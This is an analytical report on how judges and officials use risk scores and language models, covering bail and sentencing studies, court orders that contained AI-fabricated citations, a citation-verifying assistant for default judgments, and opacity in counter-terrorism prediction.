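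### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

To know whether the score improved the judge's decisions, researchers need to know which decisions were mistakes, but they can't see whether someone who got cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. The decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe, which is called the selective labels problem. Researchers can't fill in the missing outcomes from released people with the same score if the judge was responding to something the score leaves out, such as a threat described in the police officer's account.

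The trial's design gets round part of the problem. Because the last digit of the case number is effectively random, about the same share of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of them received either a signature bond, which was correct, or cash bail, which was unnecessary:

share who would stay out of trouble = correct releases + unnecessary cash bail

The left side is the same for both groups, so if the printout raises correct releases by one point, it must lower unnecessary cash bail by one point. In the trial's preliminary data, 52.4% of people in the group without the printout got a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 53.1% in the group with it. Unnecessary bail was therefore about 0.7 points lower with the printout, although nobody knows how common it was without it. Releases followed by a new arrest were also lower, at 21.3%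 with the printout and 22.4% without. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement overall or in any of the racial and gender groups they examined.

That result is imprecise. A rough calculation from these counts puts the margin of error on the judge's overall error rate at about seven percentage points in either direction. The printout changed about six decisions in every 100, so even if every change had corrected a mistake, or every change had created one, the trial could easily have missed the effect on accuracy. The PSA did not greatly change this judge's accuracy, but we cannot tell from the trial whether the judge was right to follow it in the few cases where it made a difference.

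No court let the PSA decide alone, but the researchers could work out what it would have decided and calculate the best and worst results it could have had, given the missing outcomes. It would have set cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%, and much more of that bail would have been unnecessary. A language model given the same inputs was also harsher than the judge. Whether the PSA was worse overall depends on how one weighs unnecessary cash bail against a release followed by a new arrest. The judge clearly did better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as such a release. Below that ratio, the data don't show which did better, but the PSA didn't clearly do better under any weighting the researchers tried.

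James Greiner, who helped lead the trial, told the Harvard Gazette that the tool seemed to be set too harshly and was predicting misbehaviour too often. The recommendation came from a formula that combined the scores with local considerations such as the county's resources. The result is therefore evidence against Dane County's version of the tool, but weaker evidence about how well the PSA ranks people.

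### What random assignment to judges can reveal

Most courts will never run a trial like this, but many assign cases to judges roughly at random. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, so researchers can see how such people behave when released.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used this in *Human decisions and machine predictions*, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in detail. Kleinberg's team trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if its predictions had determined who was released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about how those people would have behaved if released. They studied bail partly because the law limits what judges may consider there. When a judge's decision differs from the model's, the reason is therefore more likely to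 be a different prediction than some other aim, such as punishment.

In the simulations, the model could cut crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people whose latest charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Strict judges jailed more people from across the whole range of risk, not just more of the riskiest. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general habits without the inconsistency from one case to the next.

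These gains assume that the model's predictions settle every case, so they don't show what would happen if judges only received them as advice. The model was also more sophisticated than the checklists most courts use. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes, but replacing every decision with the algorithm's could be better or worse, depending on how one weighs releasing defendants against preventing misconduct.

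### Overrides in a city with 62 judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who had a risk score and were free to ignore it. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool recommended detaining the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest score for new arrests and releasing everyone else. Judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

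A judge who is more lenient than the tool is not necessarily worse at predicting, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the city had released the 80% with the lowest scores instead. They then took the difference in misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests among the people released:

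difference = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A positive difference means the judge chose less well than the tool. The second rate is only partly observable, because judges detained some of the people the tool would have released. To estimate it, the researchers took all defendants below a given score and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%. Many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so the extension was often short.

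By this measure, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and that 69% did worse than a lottery with the same release rate.

The estimate that a lottery could beat an experienced judge rests on the fact that 15.9% of the people judges released missed court or were arrested again, while the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the city had released everybody. If so, the people in jail were on average lower risk than the people judges released. But the second figure has a standard error of one percentage point, so the gap could be due to chance. The 69% is also uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. The comparison with the tool is more certain. The share of judges who did worse than the tool stayed close to 90% under several alternative methods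 and never fell below 74% in separate groups of defendants.

The Wisconsin judge seemed to do better than the tool, while most of these judges did worse. One likely reason is that the tool's harsh threshold worsened its results in the Dane County comparison, whereas the method of Angelova and colleagues measures only how well the tool ranks people. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still recommend bail for far too many of them. The city's judges also had less information to add. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings were held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended.

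### The judges who improve on the algorithm

About 10% of the city's judges, or roughly six people, did better than the tool. That share is uncertain, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, and the researchers say the estimates for individual judges are mostly too noisy to identify the best ones. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, which would be unlikely if their results were only luck.

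The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others and used the facts behind the score in much the same way. Years of experience, political party and a past as a prosecutor made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the better group. The only background that did was police work. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

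The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the tool did not have. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's model, this means they were better at separating useful unrecorded facts (U) from noise (ε). The weaker judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or people about whom a pretrial officer had noted a specific concern, even though both predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

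Angelova and colleagues also examined whether judges' release rates changed after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while awaiting trial on another charge. Such a case gives almost no information about the next defendant, and another judge had usually released the person. Yet over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate did not detectably change.

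The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they could not assign judges to use particular facts. It still gives courts a reason not to set a target for how often judges override, since halving every judge's overrides would remove good corrections along with bad ones.

### Two studies of Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003 to help judges send fewer low-risk people to jail or prison. A tool is harder to evaluate in sentencing than in bail decisions, because sentencing judges have aims besides preventing another crime.

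*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the risk assessment tool that Virginia's courts adopted. An earlier version of the paper reported that sentences became longer for people with higher scores and shorter for people with lower ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The study detected no reduction in incarceration and no gain in public safety.

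Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports much more favourable results from a study, led by Yi-Jen Ho, of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. The AI tool recommended alternatives to jail, such as probation, for people it scored as low-risk. Its recommendations raised their chance of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average.

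Both findings about jail could be true, because they cover different groups. The Tulane figures are about people whom the tool recommended for alternatives. Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of adopting the tool, including on people whom judges treated more harshly because of it. Suppose 100 people with low scores each serve a month less and 100 with high scores each serve a month more. A study of the low scorers would find that the tool cuts jail time by a month per person, while a study of both groups would find no overall change.

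The conflict over reoffending is harder to resolve. In the Tulane study, when the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, about 14% of people reoffended if the judge agreed and 25.71% if the judge incarcerated them. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces both incarceration and reoffending, but these figures can't establish that. A judge who jailed someone the tool rated low-risk may have read something worrying in the file, and that person might have reoffended after any sentence. Jail may also have made some people more likely to reoffend, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

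By contrast, Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that following the tool in every case would have meant fewer people behind bars and slightly more reoffending. The simulation assumes that people in jail would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges were right to see some of the people they jailed as more dangerous, the increase in reoffending would be larger.

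The two studies agree more closely about race. In the Tulane study, judges sentenced Black and white defendants about equally harshly on the basis of their scores alone. But when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges refused it more often for Black defendants, who were 6% less likely to receive an alternative than similar white defendants and served about a month longer. Stevenson and Doleac also found that race predicted how judges departed from the tool's advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants. Unrecorded differences between cases might explain part of this gap. Even so, looking at scores alone isn't enough to judge a tool's fairness, because the people who use it can add a disparity when they decide which defendants' low-risk scores to follow.

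Discretion doesn't always widen racial gaps, though. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities in release than the tool would have, and the judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to be fairer. A review of 21 articles cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence that risk assessments changed racial disparities overall, but it also reported a shortage of good studies.

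### Do judges rely on the scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on risk scores or use them as a mental shortcut. They add that the scores' declining influence in Virginia should calm fears of automation bias. This seems right as a description of how judges generally behave. Judges in the courts described here did not simply approve whatever the tool recommended. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges would have predicted misconduct better if they had followed the tool more often, so rejecting good advice was a more common failing there than following bad advice.

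The wider research is too weak to add much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found risk assessments reduced incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. That would lower a jailing rate of 40% to about 30%, though they call the reduction small. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Frequent overrides also don't show that judges think independently in the remaining cases. A judge might reject the tool's advice when the facts are clear and defer to it when they aren't, and an average across all cases would hide this. The preliminary analysis of the Dane County trial found signs that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky. The evidence is thin, but opposite effects like these could produce an average effect close to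 zero.

The evidence of influence is stronger in borderline cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40% more common. Albright suggests that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging for the judge, who could share the blame with the tool if a released person committed a crime.

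Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct hardly changed. The tool had not become more accurate during that period, so the judges were probably responding to the political risk of releasing the wrong person. The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed judges about risk scores and also found that they used them selectively.

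Some of this is probably self-protection, as with the Canadian judges and lawyers, rather than automation bias. A lenient recommendation may also sometimes give a judge the confidence to order a release that was already the right decision. But these findings make high override rates less reassuring, because a judge who overrides a tool in a third of cases may still follow it when a case is close or an election is near.

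A judge who ignores the score may not weigh everything else carefully either. In a 1975 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, judges said they considered many factors when setting bail, but their decisions appeared to depend almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

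## What happens when courts use language models?

A risk score gives a judge a number, but the judge still has to do the reasoning. A language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to write text, can supply the reasoning too. It can summarise the facts, set out the law, cite earlier cases and draft an order ready for the judge to sign. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that judges over-rely on risk scores, but that finding may not apply to drafts written by language models.

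### Why a draft is harder to check than a score

A judge can treat a score of 5 as one rough estimate, but a draft order written by a language model makes dozens of separate claims, such as who the parties are, what a statute bans and what another court decided in 1987. Each claim is true or false and can be looked up, which should make mistakes easier to find. But if a draft cites 20 cases and each takes five minutes to find and read, checking them all takes 100 minutes, which may be most of the time the model saved.

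A draft also looks as if someone has already checked it. A law clerk who cites a case by name, court and page number has normally looked the case up, so judges have had good reason to treat a well-formed citation as a sign of research. A language model can produce an equally well-formed citation to a case that doesn't exist, which lawyers call a hallucination. The invented case tends to fit the argument neatly, so it doesn't look out of place.

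Omissions are even harder to spot. If a model leaves out the one page in the file that contradicts the claim, the draft will read just as smoothly, and a judge who reads only the draft has no reason to look for the missing page.

### Orders that cited things that did not exist

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. An appeals court later found that his order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The order also quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, and cited declarations from four people who, the appeals court wrote, "may not even exist".

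The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate's court replaced the order with a corrected version, called the mistakes clerical and refused to restore the original to the public record. But the corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). The news outlet Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month.

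Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, on an early draft, and that the draft had reached the public docket without his chambers' usual review. If so, the first order resulted from a failure to check rather than from someone weighing the evidence and deferring to the tool. In October 2026 the appeals court cancelled a later injunction Wingate had issued against the law and sent the case to a different judge, but imposed no sanction. It acted partly because of the inventions, but it also faulted his reading of Supreme Court precedent.

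Another federal judge, Julien Neals of New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in July 2025 after a lawyer wrote to him that it misstated case outcomes and contained fake quotes (ABA Journal, *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*). Neals blamed an intern who had used generative AI.

In state courts, lawyers have also introduced invented cases. Many state judges sign proposed orders written by one side's lawyer. A Georgia trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by a lawyer, that relied on nonexistent cases in refusing to reopen a divorce. The state's Court of Appeals vacated the order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) calls it the first such order that its author had seen a court identify.

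A year later the same appeals court reviewed another order, this time drafted by the plaintiffs' attorney, that misquoted cases and relied on at least one hallucinated case. The court called the lawyer's conduct "troubling" and the trial court's failure to notice "regrettable" (EDRM, *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, 2026). A court commissioner in San Diego, California, approved an order with fake citations in a dispute over custody of a dog. The appeal court fined the lawyer $5,000 and warned judges to verify authorities before they sign orders (Daily Journal, *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*, 2026).

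These cases don't show how often it happens. Opposing lawyers or appeals brought them to light, and many orders are never appealed or closely checked by an opposing lawyer.

### What the courts changed

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the different remedies the two federal judges chose. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, and his staff must print each cited case and attach it to the final version. Neals banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders, and added several levels of review.

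Printing the cases is a good check against invented ones, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. It would have caught *Cousins*, but not the 11 invented plaintiffs or the phrases that don't appear in the statute. Catching those depends on the second reviewer comparing the draft with the file.

A ban takes fewer resources but relies on people obeying it. Neals said the intern's law school already prohibited using AI in internships, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Banning a judge's staff from using AI also does nothing about proposed orders that lawyers write with it. The same article quotes judges and law professors who think courts have more to gain from using the technology.

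The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025. It allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI tools and suggests that they consider whether to disclose that use.

Appeal courts also have to decide what to do with a ruling that rests partly on invented law. Normally they can uphold a right result that a judge reached for the wrong reason. Mixon (2026), in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, argues that they should instead automatically reverse a ruling that relies on fabricated authority, whether or not it changed the outcome, because nobody can review reasoning built on cases that don't exist. This seems fair when the winning side's lawyer wrote the order, since the side that caused the error loses its benefit. It seems harsher in a case like the Mississippi one, where a judge's clerk made the mistake and the plaintiffs had done nothing wrong.

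### A tool that has to quote the file

In debt collection cases, there is usually no opposing lawyer to notice errors. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, only 6% of people sued for debt respond. When they don't, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a win without a contest, and court staff have to check the claim themselves. They spend about four minutes on each case and verify more than a dozen requirements, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026).

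The researchers, mostly from Stanford, worked with the court's judges and attorneys. They first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Three law students checked each case independently, taking about 14 minutes per case, and the researchers used the majority view. They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have barred judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In another 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% the plaintiff should have corrected the paperwork before judgment.

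The court reviews up to 30,000 of these requests a year, so at a rate of 4%, about 1,200 people would lose cases that the court should have rejected. This estimate is rough because 4% of a sample of 188 is only seven or eight cases. The true rate could easily be 2% or nearly 8%.

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that works through a case in steps:

1. Software turns the scanned filings, about 55 pages on average, into text and splits it by page.
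2. For each requirement, such as the date of the last payment, a search picks out the 4 or 10 most relevant pages.
3. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, extracts the quotes and tables that bear on the requirement.
4. A program looks for each extract in the original filing. It discards any it can't find and replaces the rest with the exact original wording.
5. Only then does the model write its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the surviving extracts. The reviewer can click on a citation to see the passage highlighted on the original page.

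The Mississippi draft lacked the fourth step, which rejects any citation whose quote isn't in the file and lets a reviewer check a real quote in seconds. Even with this step, a quote may not prove the point, and a page the search missed may contradict it.

To test the assistant, the researchers recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant took 25.9% less time and were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements. Averaging the published results over the seven requirements gives about 88% accuracy for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for the two together. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

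Despite the overall gain, results differed greatly between kinds of error. The counts below come from the percentages that Worledge and colleagues report for 204 reviews in each group.

| What the defect should have led to | Defective cases | Caught by students alone | Caught with the assistant | Sound cases accepted: alone / with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection of the claim | 11 | 8 | 9 | 82% / 91% |
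| A smaller judgment | 18 | 11 | 17 | 93% / 91% |
| Corrected paperwork | 44 | 38 | 39 | 69% / 82% |

The assistant clearly helped students notice when a plaintiff was asking for too much money. For the most serious defects, the improvement was one extra case out of 11, which could easily be due to chance. Much of the remaining gain came from fewer false alarms, because students working alone often rejected paperwork that was in order.

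Unlike the suspicious students, the court rejects too few requests. In a random sample, it rejected none on these grounds, although six had defects that should have barred judgment. An assistant that flags defects might therefore help the court more than it helped the students, provided the staff act on the flags.

### Which wrong recommendations got through

Worledge and colleagues measured reliance by looking at the cases where the assistant was wrong. Users caught most of its mistakes, but for several requirements they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had got right. These losses were small, and the gains from accepting correct advice on points that unaided students had got wrong outweighed them.

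The unaided students give only a rough idea of what would have happened without the advice, because different students reviewed the case in each group. Some of the apparent over-reliance may only mean that one student was more careful than another.

The bigger doubt is about time, because the students had up to ten minutes per case and court staff have about four. The students also had a checklist that the court does not normally use. The reported times imply that they spent roughly 5.8 minutes on the seven requirements without the assistant and 4.3 minutes with it. The second figure is encouragingly close to what staff have, but it is an average, and the students could take longer over a hard case. A clerk with a queue can't always do that, and could easily skip checking the assistant's citations.

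Court staff also have experience that the students lacked, and their trust in the assistant may rise or fall over months of use. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which should show whether reviewers keep opening the citations.

### Would lay jurors defer to an AI?

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as a judge by giving it a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The model followed precedent and, unlike the human judges, was not swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which is legally irrelevant.

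*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases. It found that the models' sentences varied less than the judges' sentences did, and were closer to the judges' average. This shows consistency more than accuracy, because a program that always gave the average sentence would be perfect by this measure even if the average were too harsh.

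If a court presented an AI's opinion alongside a judge's, lay people might give one more weight than the other. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, tested this in Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help decide the sentence. The two online experiments had 1,735 and 1,731 participants. Each participant read about a killing and chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). For half the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI recommended a suspended sentence, and for the other half the recommendations were reversed.

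The killing also varied. In the first experiment, a woman strangled either a husband who had regularly beaten her or a chronically ill husband she was fed up with. In the second, a man killed either his terminally ill mother, who wanted to die, or a mother who was pressing him to move out. The researchers expected people to side with the human judge when there were mitigating circumstances, since these seem to call for human understanding.

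| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 787 | 860 |
| Average sentence with mitigating circumstances | 3.43 | 3.64 |
| Average sentence without them | 5.20 | 5.98 |
| Effect of the circumstances (partial η²) | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Effect of whether judge or AI wanted prison (partial η²) | 0.00 (p = 0.75) | 0.00 (p = 0.10) |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. The circumstances of the killing strongly affected people's answers, but whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison had no detectable effect. People also didn't favour the judge when there were mitigating circumstances.

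Watamura and colleagues conclude that people deferred to the judge and the AI equally. The experiments show that neither had more influence than the other, but not that either had any. The judge and the AI always made opposite recommendations, so equal influence would cancel out and produce the same results as no influence, and there was no comparison group that decided without advice.

More than half the participants also failed at least one of three attention checks, and the main analysis excludes them. The AI gave only a verdict, without any reasoning, whereas a real language model would give jurors several persuasive paragraphs. These experiments therefore test how people respond to a score more than how they respond to a draft opinion.

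### Public approval without real scrutiny

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that people see decisions by algorithms as less fair than decisions by human judges. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a human reviewer would change that. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

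With a human reviewer, the fairness gap disappeared. In an earlier version of the work, summarised by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), the researchers also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, and a brief review was enough to close the gap. In the published results, however, the gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

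Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. The risk is serious because telling people in the experiment how much reviewing the judge did made little difference to them. A court that admitted to only glancing at each case might therefore face no more complaints than one that read every file. Thorough review costs money, and public opinion would give the court little reason to pay for it.

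The participants may reasonably value having a person who is answerable for the decision, which even a brief review provides. They were also judging other people's cases, and somebody who had just lost a paycheck to an invalid debt claim would probably care whether anyone had opened the file. But most of the Los Angeles defendants never appear in court, so few are likely to find out whether anyone did.

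Language models could make public approval an even poorer guide to how carefully a decision was scrutinized. Henning and Langenbach found in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. Writing those reasons used to take a judge or clerk some work, and could expose a weak argument. A model can now write them in seconds for either side of a case. Worledge and colleagues cite research showing that a model's explanation does not necessarily reflect how it reached its answer.

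## What makes counter-terrorism predictions opaque?

A traveller whom officers repeatedly stop at airports may never learn that a list or a model is the reason, and the officers may not know why the traveller was flagged either. By contrast, a defendant in Utah can add up his own PSA points, and someone sued for debt in Los Angeles can read the claim and answer it. Some secrecy in counter-terrorism makes sense, because a plotter who knew the criteria could avoid meeting them. But secrecy also hides mistakes, which are numerous when a tool searches whole populations for something as rare as terrorism.

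### Four kinds of tool

The simplest tool is a watch-list, a database of people whom an agency wants to stop, search or follow. Software can help decide who goes on the list and match names against it. In *Predicting Enemies* (2018), the American law professor Ashley Deeks cites a 2006 government report on algorithms for compiling no-fly lists. She also describes cases in which the government refused to tell people whether they were on such a list, or why. The staff may not know the reasons either. Deeks quotes the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who wrote in 2008 that the list's administrators could not understand what the program's inferences were based on.

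Passenger-data screening is better documented, at least in Europe. Airlines collect booking data, known as passenger name records (PNR), for commercial reasons, and governments reuse it to pick out "risky" travellers, as *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* describes. Under an EU directive, airlines send this data to a national passenger information unit for every flight into or out of the EU. Software compares it with databases of wanted people and with criteria that officials have set in advance. A person must review each match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. The public can read these rules but not the criteria.

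Communications-pattern analysis looks for suspicious habits in phone records. The best-known example is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program revealed by leaked documents. McKendrick (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, writes that it searched data from 55 million phones in Pakistan for patterns like those of a small group of known terrorist couriers. It reportedly found half of the known couriers and wrongly flagged 0.008% of other users. How the agency used the results is less clear. Deeks describes the program as a way to find people close to al-Qaeda who might have useful intelligence, while Yee (2025), in *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis*, writes that the US used it in drone strikes.

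Individual risk scoring rates people one at a time, as courts do. *States' Prevention of Terrorism and the Rule of Law* (2022), from the counter-terrorism research foundation ICCT, gives the example of RADAR-iTE, which Germany's federal police introduced in 2017 to assess potential Islamist attackers. A high score can lead to wiretaps, electronic monitoring or preventive detention. ICCT presents it as an AI system, but the German name is short for a "rule-based analysis", so it may be closer to the PSA's checklist than to SKYNET. The tool's purpose and possible consequences are public, but a person whose phone the police are tapping is unlikely to know that a score contributed to the decision.

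### Where the reasons get lost

The most obvious source of opacity is that agencies classify information about their algorithms. People may not know that an agency uses an algorithm at all, and if they do, they may be unable to get its code or training data. The agency chooses to keep this information secret, and it can choose differently for different audiences. For example, it could disclose all of it to a judge with a security clearance without disclosing any of it to the public.

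Trade secrets can prevent even the agency that uses a tool from learning how it works. Deeks mentions Beware, a commercial system that rated people in Fresno, California, as red, yellow or green according to the threat they supposedly posed. The company refused to tell either the city council or the police officers who used the ratings how someone became "red". When a contractor trains a model, government lawyers may likewise be unable to trace the data that went into it.

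A complex model can remain opaque after full disclosure. Most people can't read source code, and in machine learning the code doesn't contain the decision rule in a readable form, because the rule is learned from data. A reviewer may see every phone record and every line of the program and still not be able to explain why one man scored higher than his brother. Secrecy can make even a simple system opaque, as when a watch-list uses a very simple rule that nobody outside the agency is allowed to see.

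An analyst's uncertainty can also be lost before the information reaches the person who decides. Yee describes how US officials chose drone targets in Somalia and Yemen from 2011 to 2013, according to documents a whistleblower leaked to the news outlet The Intercept. Analysts condensed intercepted calls, emails and other intelligence into a short profile called a "baseball card". A committee of officials considered it, and the president gave final approval. An official near the top of this chain could easily read a phone number on the card as a fact, even if the analyst who linked it to the target had doubts. The whistleblower said that analysts often attributed phones to the wrong people, and might discover only months or years later that a phone they had linked to a target was actually his mother's.

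Some uncertainty comes from the training labels, before the software makes any prediction. A model needs examples that someone has labelled "terrorist", but Yee points out that governments disagree about what the word means, as do agencies within the same government. One review of more than 100 definitions found at most one common element, the production of violence. Even that is missing from a 2014 Saudi law that treated calling for atheist thought as terrorism. A model trained on labels like these could match them almost perfectly while mostly identifying atheists, and its accuracy figure would not reveal this.

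Missing feedback is the hardest problem to fix, because agencies often cannot find out whether a prediction was right. If police detain a man because of a high score and no attack follows, he may never have planned one, or the detention may have stopped him. If a strike kills him, nobody can see what he would have done. Agencies learn most from mild responses, such as watching a flagged person and finding nothing, and least from drastic ones. Where courts assign bail cases to judges at random, researchers can partly solve this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, but nobody assigns terrorism suspects to officers at random.

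### Krebs's three problems

The legal scholar Shiri Krebs argues in *Predictive Technologies and Opaque Epistemology in Counterterrorism Decision-Making* (2021) that these gaps change how officials decide. "Opaque epistemology" refers to ways of knowing that outsiders, and often insiders, can't inspect.

She first argues that the outputs look objective but hide subjective and speculative elements. Her shorter article, *Predictive Technologies in Preventive Counterterrorism* (2021), explains how this happens. Sensors have blind spots and databases have missing or corrupt entries, but the user sees only the finished image or score and focuses on that. People then fill the gaps with what they expect. They tend to overestimate the chance of anything that comes easily to mind, which psychologists call availability bias, so an analyst who has spent months studying insurgents may see one in a blurred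 figure. That guess then looks like something the machine detected, and it can anchor later judgements, such as an estimate of how many civilians are nearby.

Krebs then argues that officials come to accept uncertainty as the normal basis for knowledge. An official with a risk score decides, without a trial, whether the risk is high enough to act on, whereas a court decides whether the evidence proves that a man did something. Krebs calls this a move from juridical to administrative decision-making. She holds the UN Security Council partly responsible, because it accepted low standards of proof in its sanctions against suspected terrorists and so made those standards seem legitimate elsewhere, including on the battlefield.

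National laws have moved in the same direction. ICCT reports that in 2006 the Netherlands lowered the threshold for special investigative powers in terrorism cases from "reasonable suspicion" to "indications". In 2017 France made house searches and assigned-residence orders an ordinary part of counter-terrorism, outside the criminal courts. Predictive technology probably didn't cause the Dutch change, which came before most of the tools described here. It seems more likely that legislators feared attacks, and that predictive tools later made the lower threshold easier to use.

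Finally, Krebs argues that when a decision turns out badly, officials can blame the technology, as military investigators did after several strikes on civilians. If investigators accept a faulty image as the explanation for a death, nobody has to ask why people trusted the image, and the same thing can happen again. This also follows from her first point, because people can more easily blame a machine for an error when they can't see the human guesses behind its output.

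Krebs's evidence comes largely from operations that went wrong. These can show how a limited output misleads people, but not how often it does, because militaries seldom publish inquiries into strikes that hit the right target. Her claim about standards of proof doesn't depend on anyone misreading a score, because an official could understand that a score is uncertain and still act on it because the law now allows it.

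### The double black box

Deeks uses the phrase "double black box" for an opaque algorithm inside an operation that is already secret. Secrecy and complexity are worse together than either is alone, because each blocks the usual remedy for the other. Outsiders can test the results of a model that is too complex to explain, as researchers have done with COMPAS, but they need to see the cases, which secrecy prevents. Cleared insiders can still examine the reasons for a secret operation, unless those reasons depend on software whose output they cannot understand.

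Courts do little to make counter-terrorism predictions less opaque. Eric Loomis could not see how COMPAS calculated his score, but he knew about the score and could challenge it. A person detained by a foreign army may not know that an algorithm was involved. Deeks notes that US judges have dismissed challenges to counter-terrorism operations because the plaintiff had no standing to sue or because a trial would expose state secrets.

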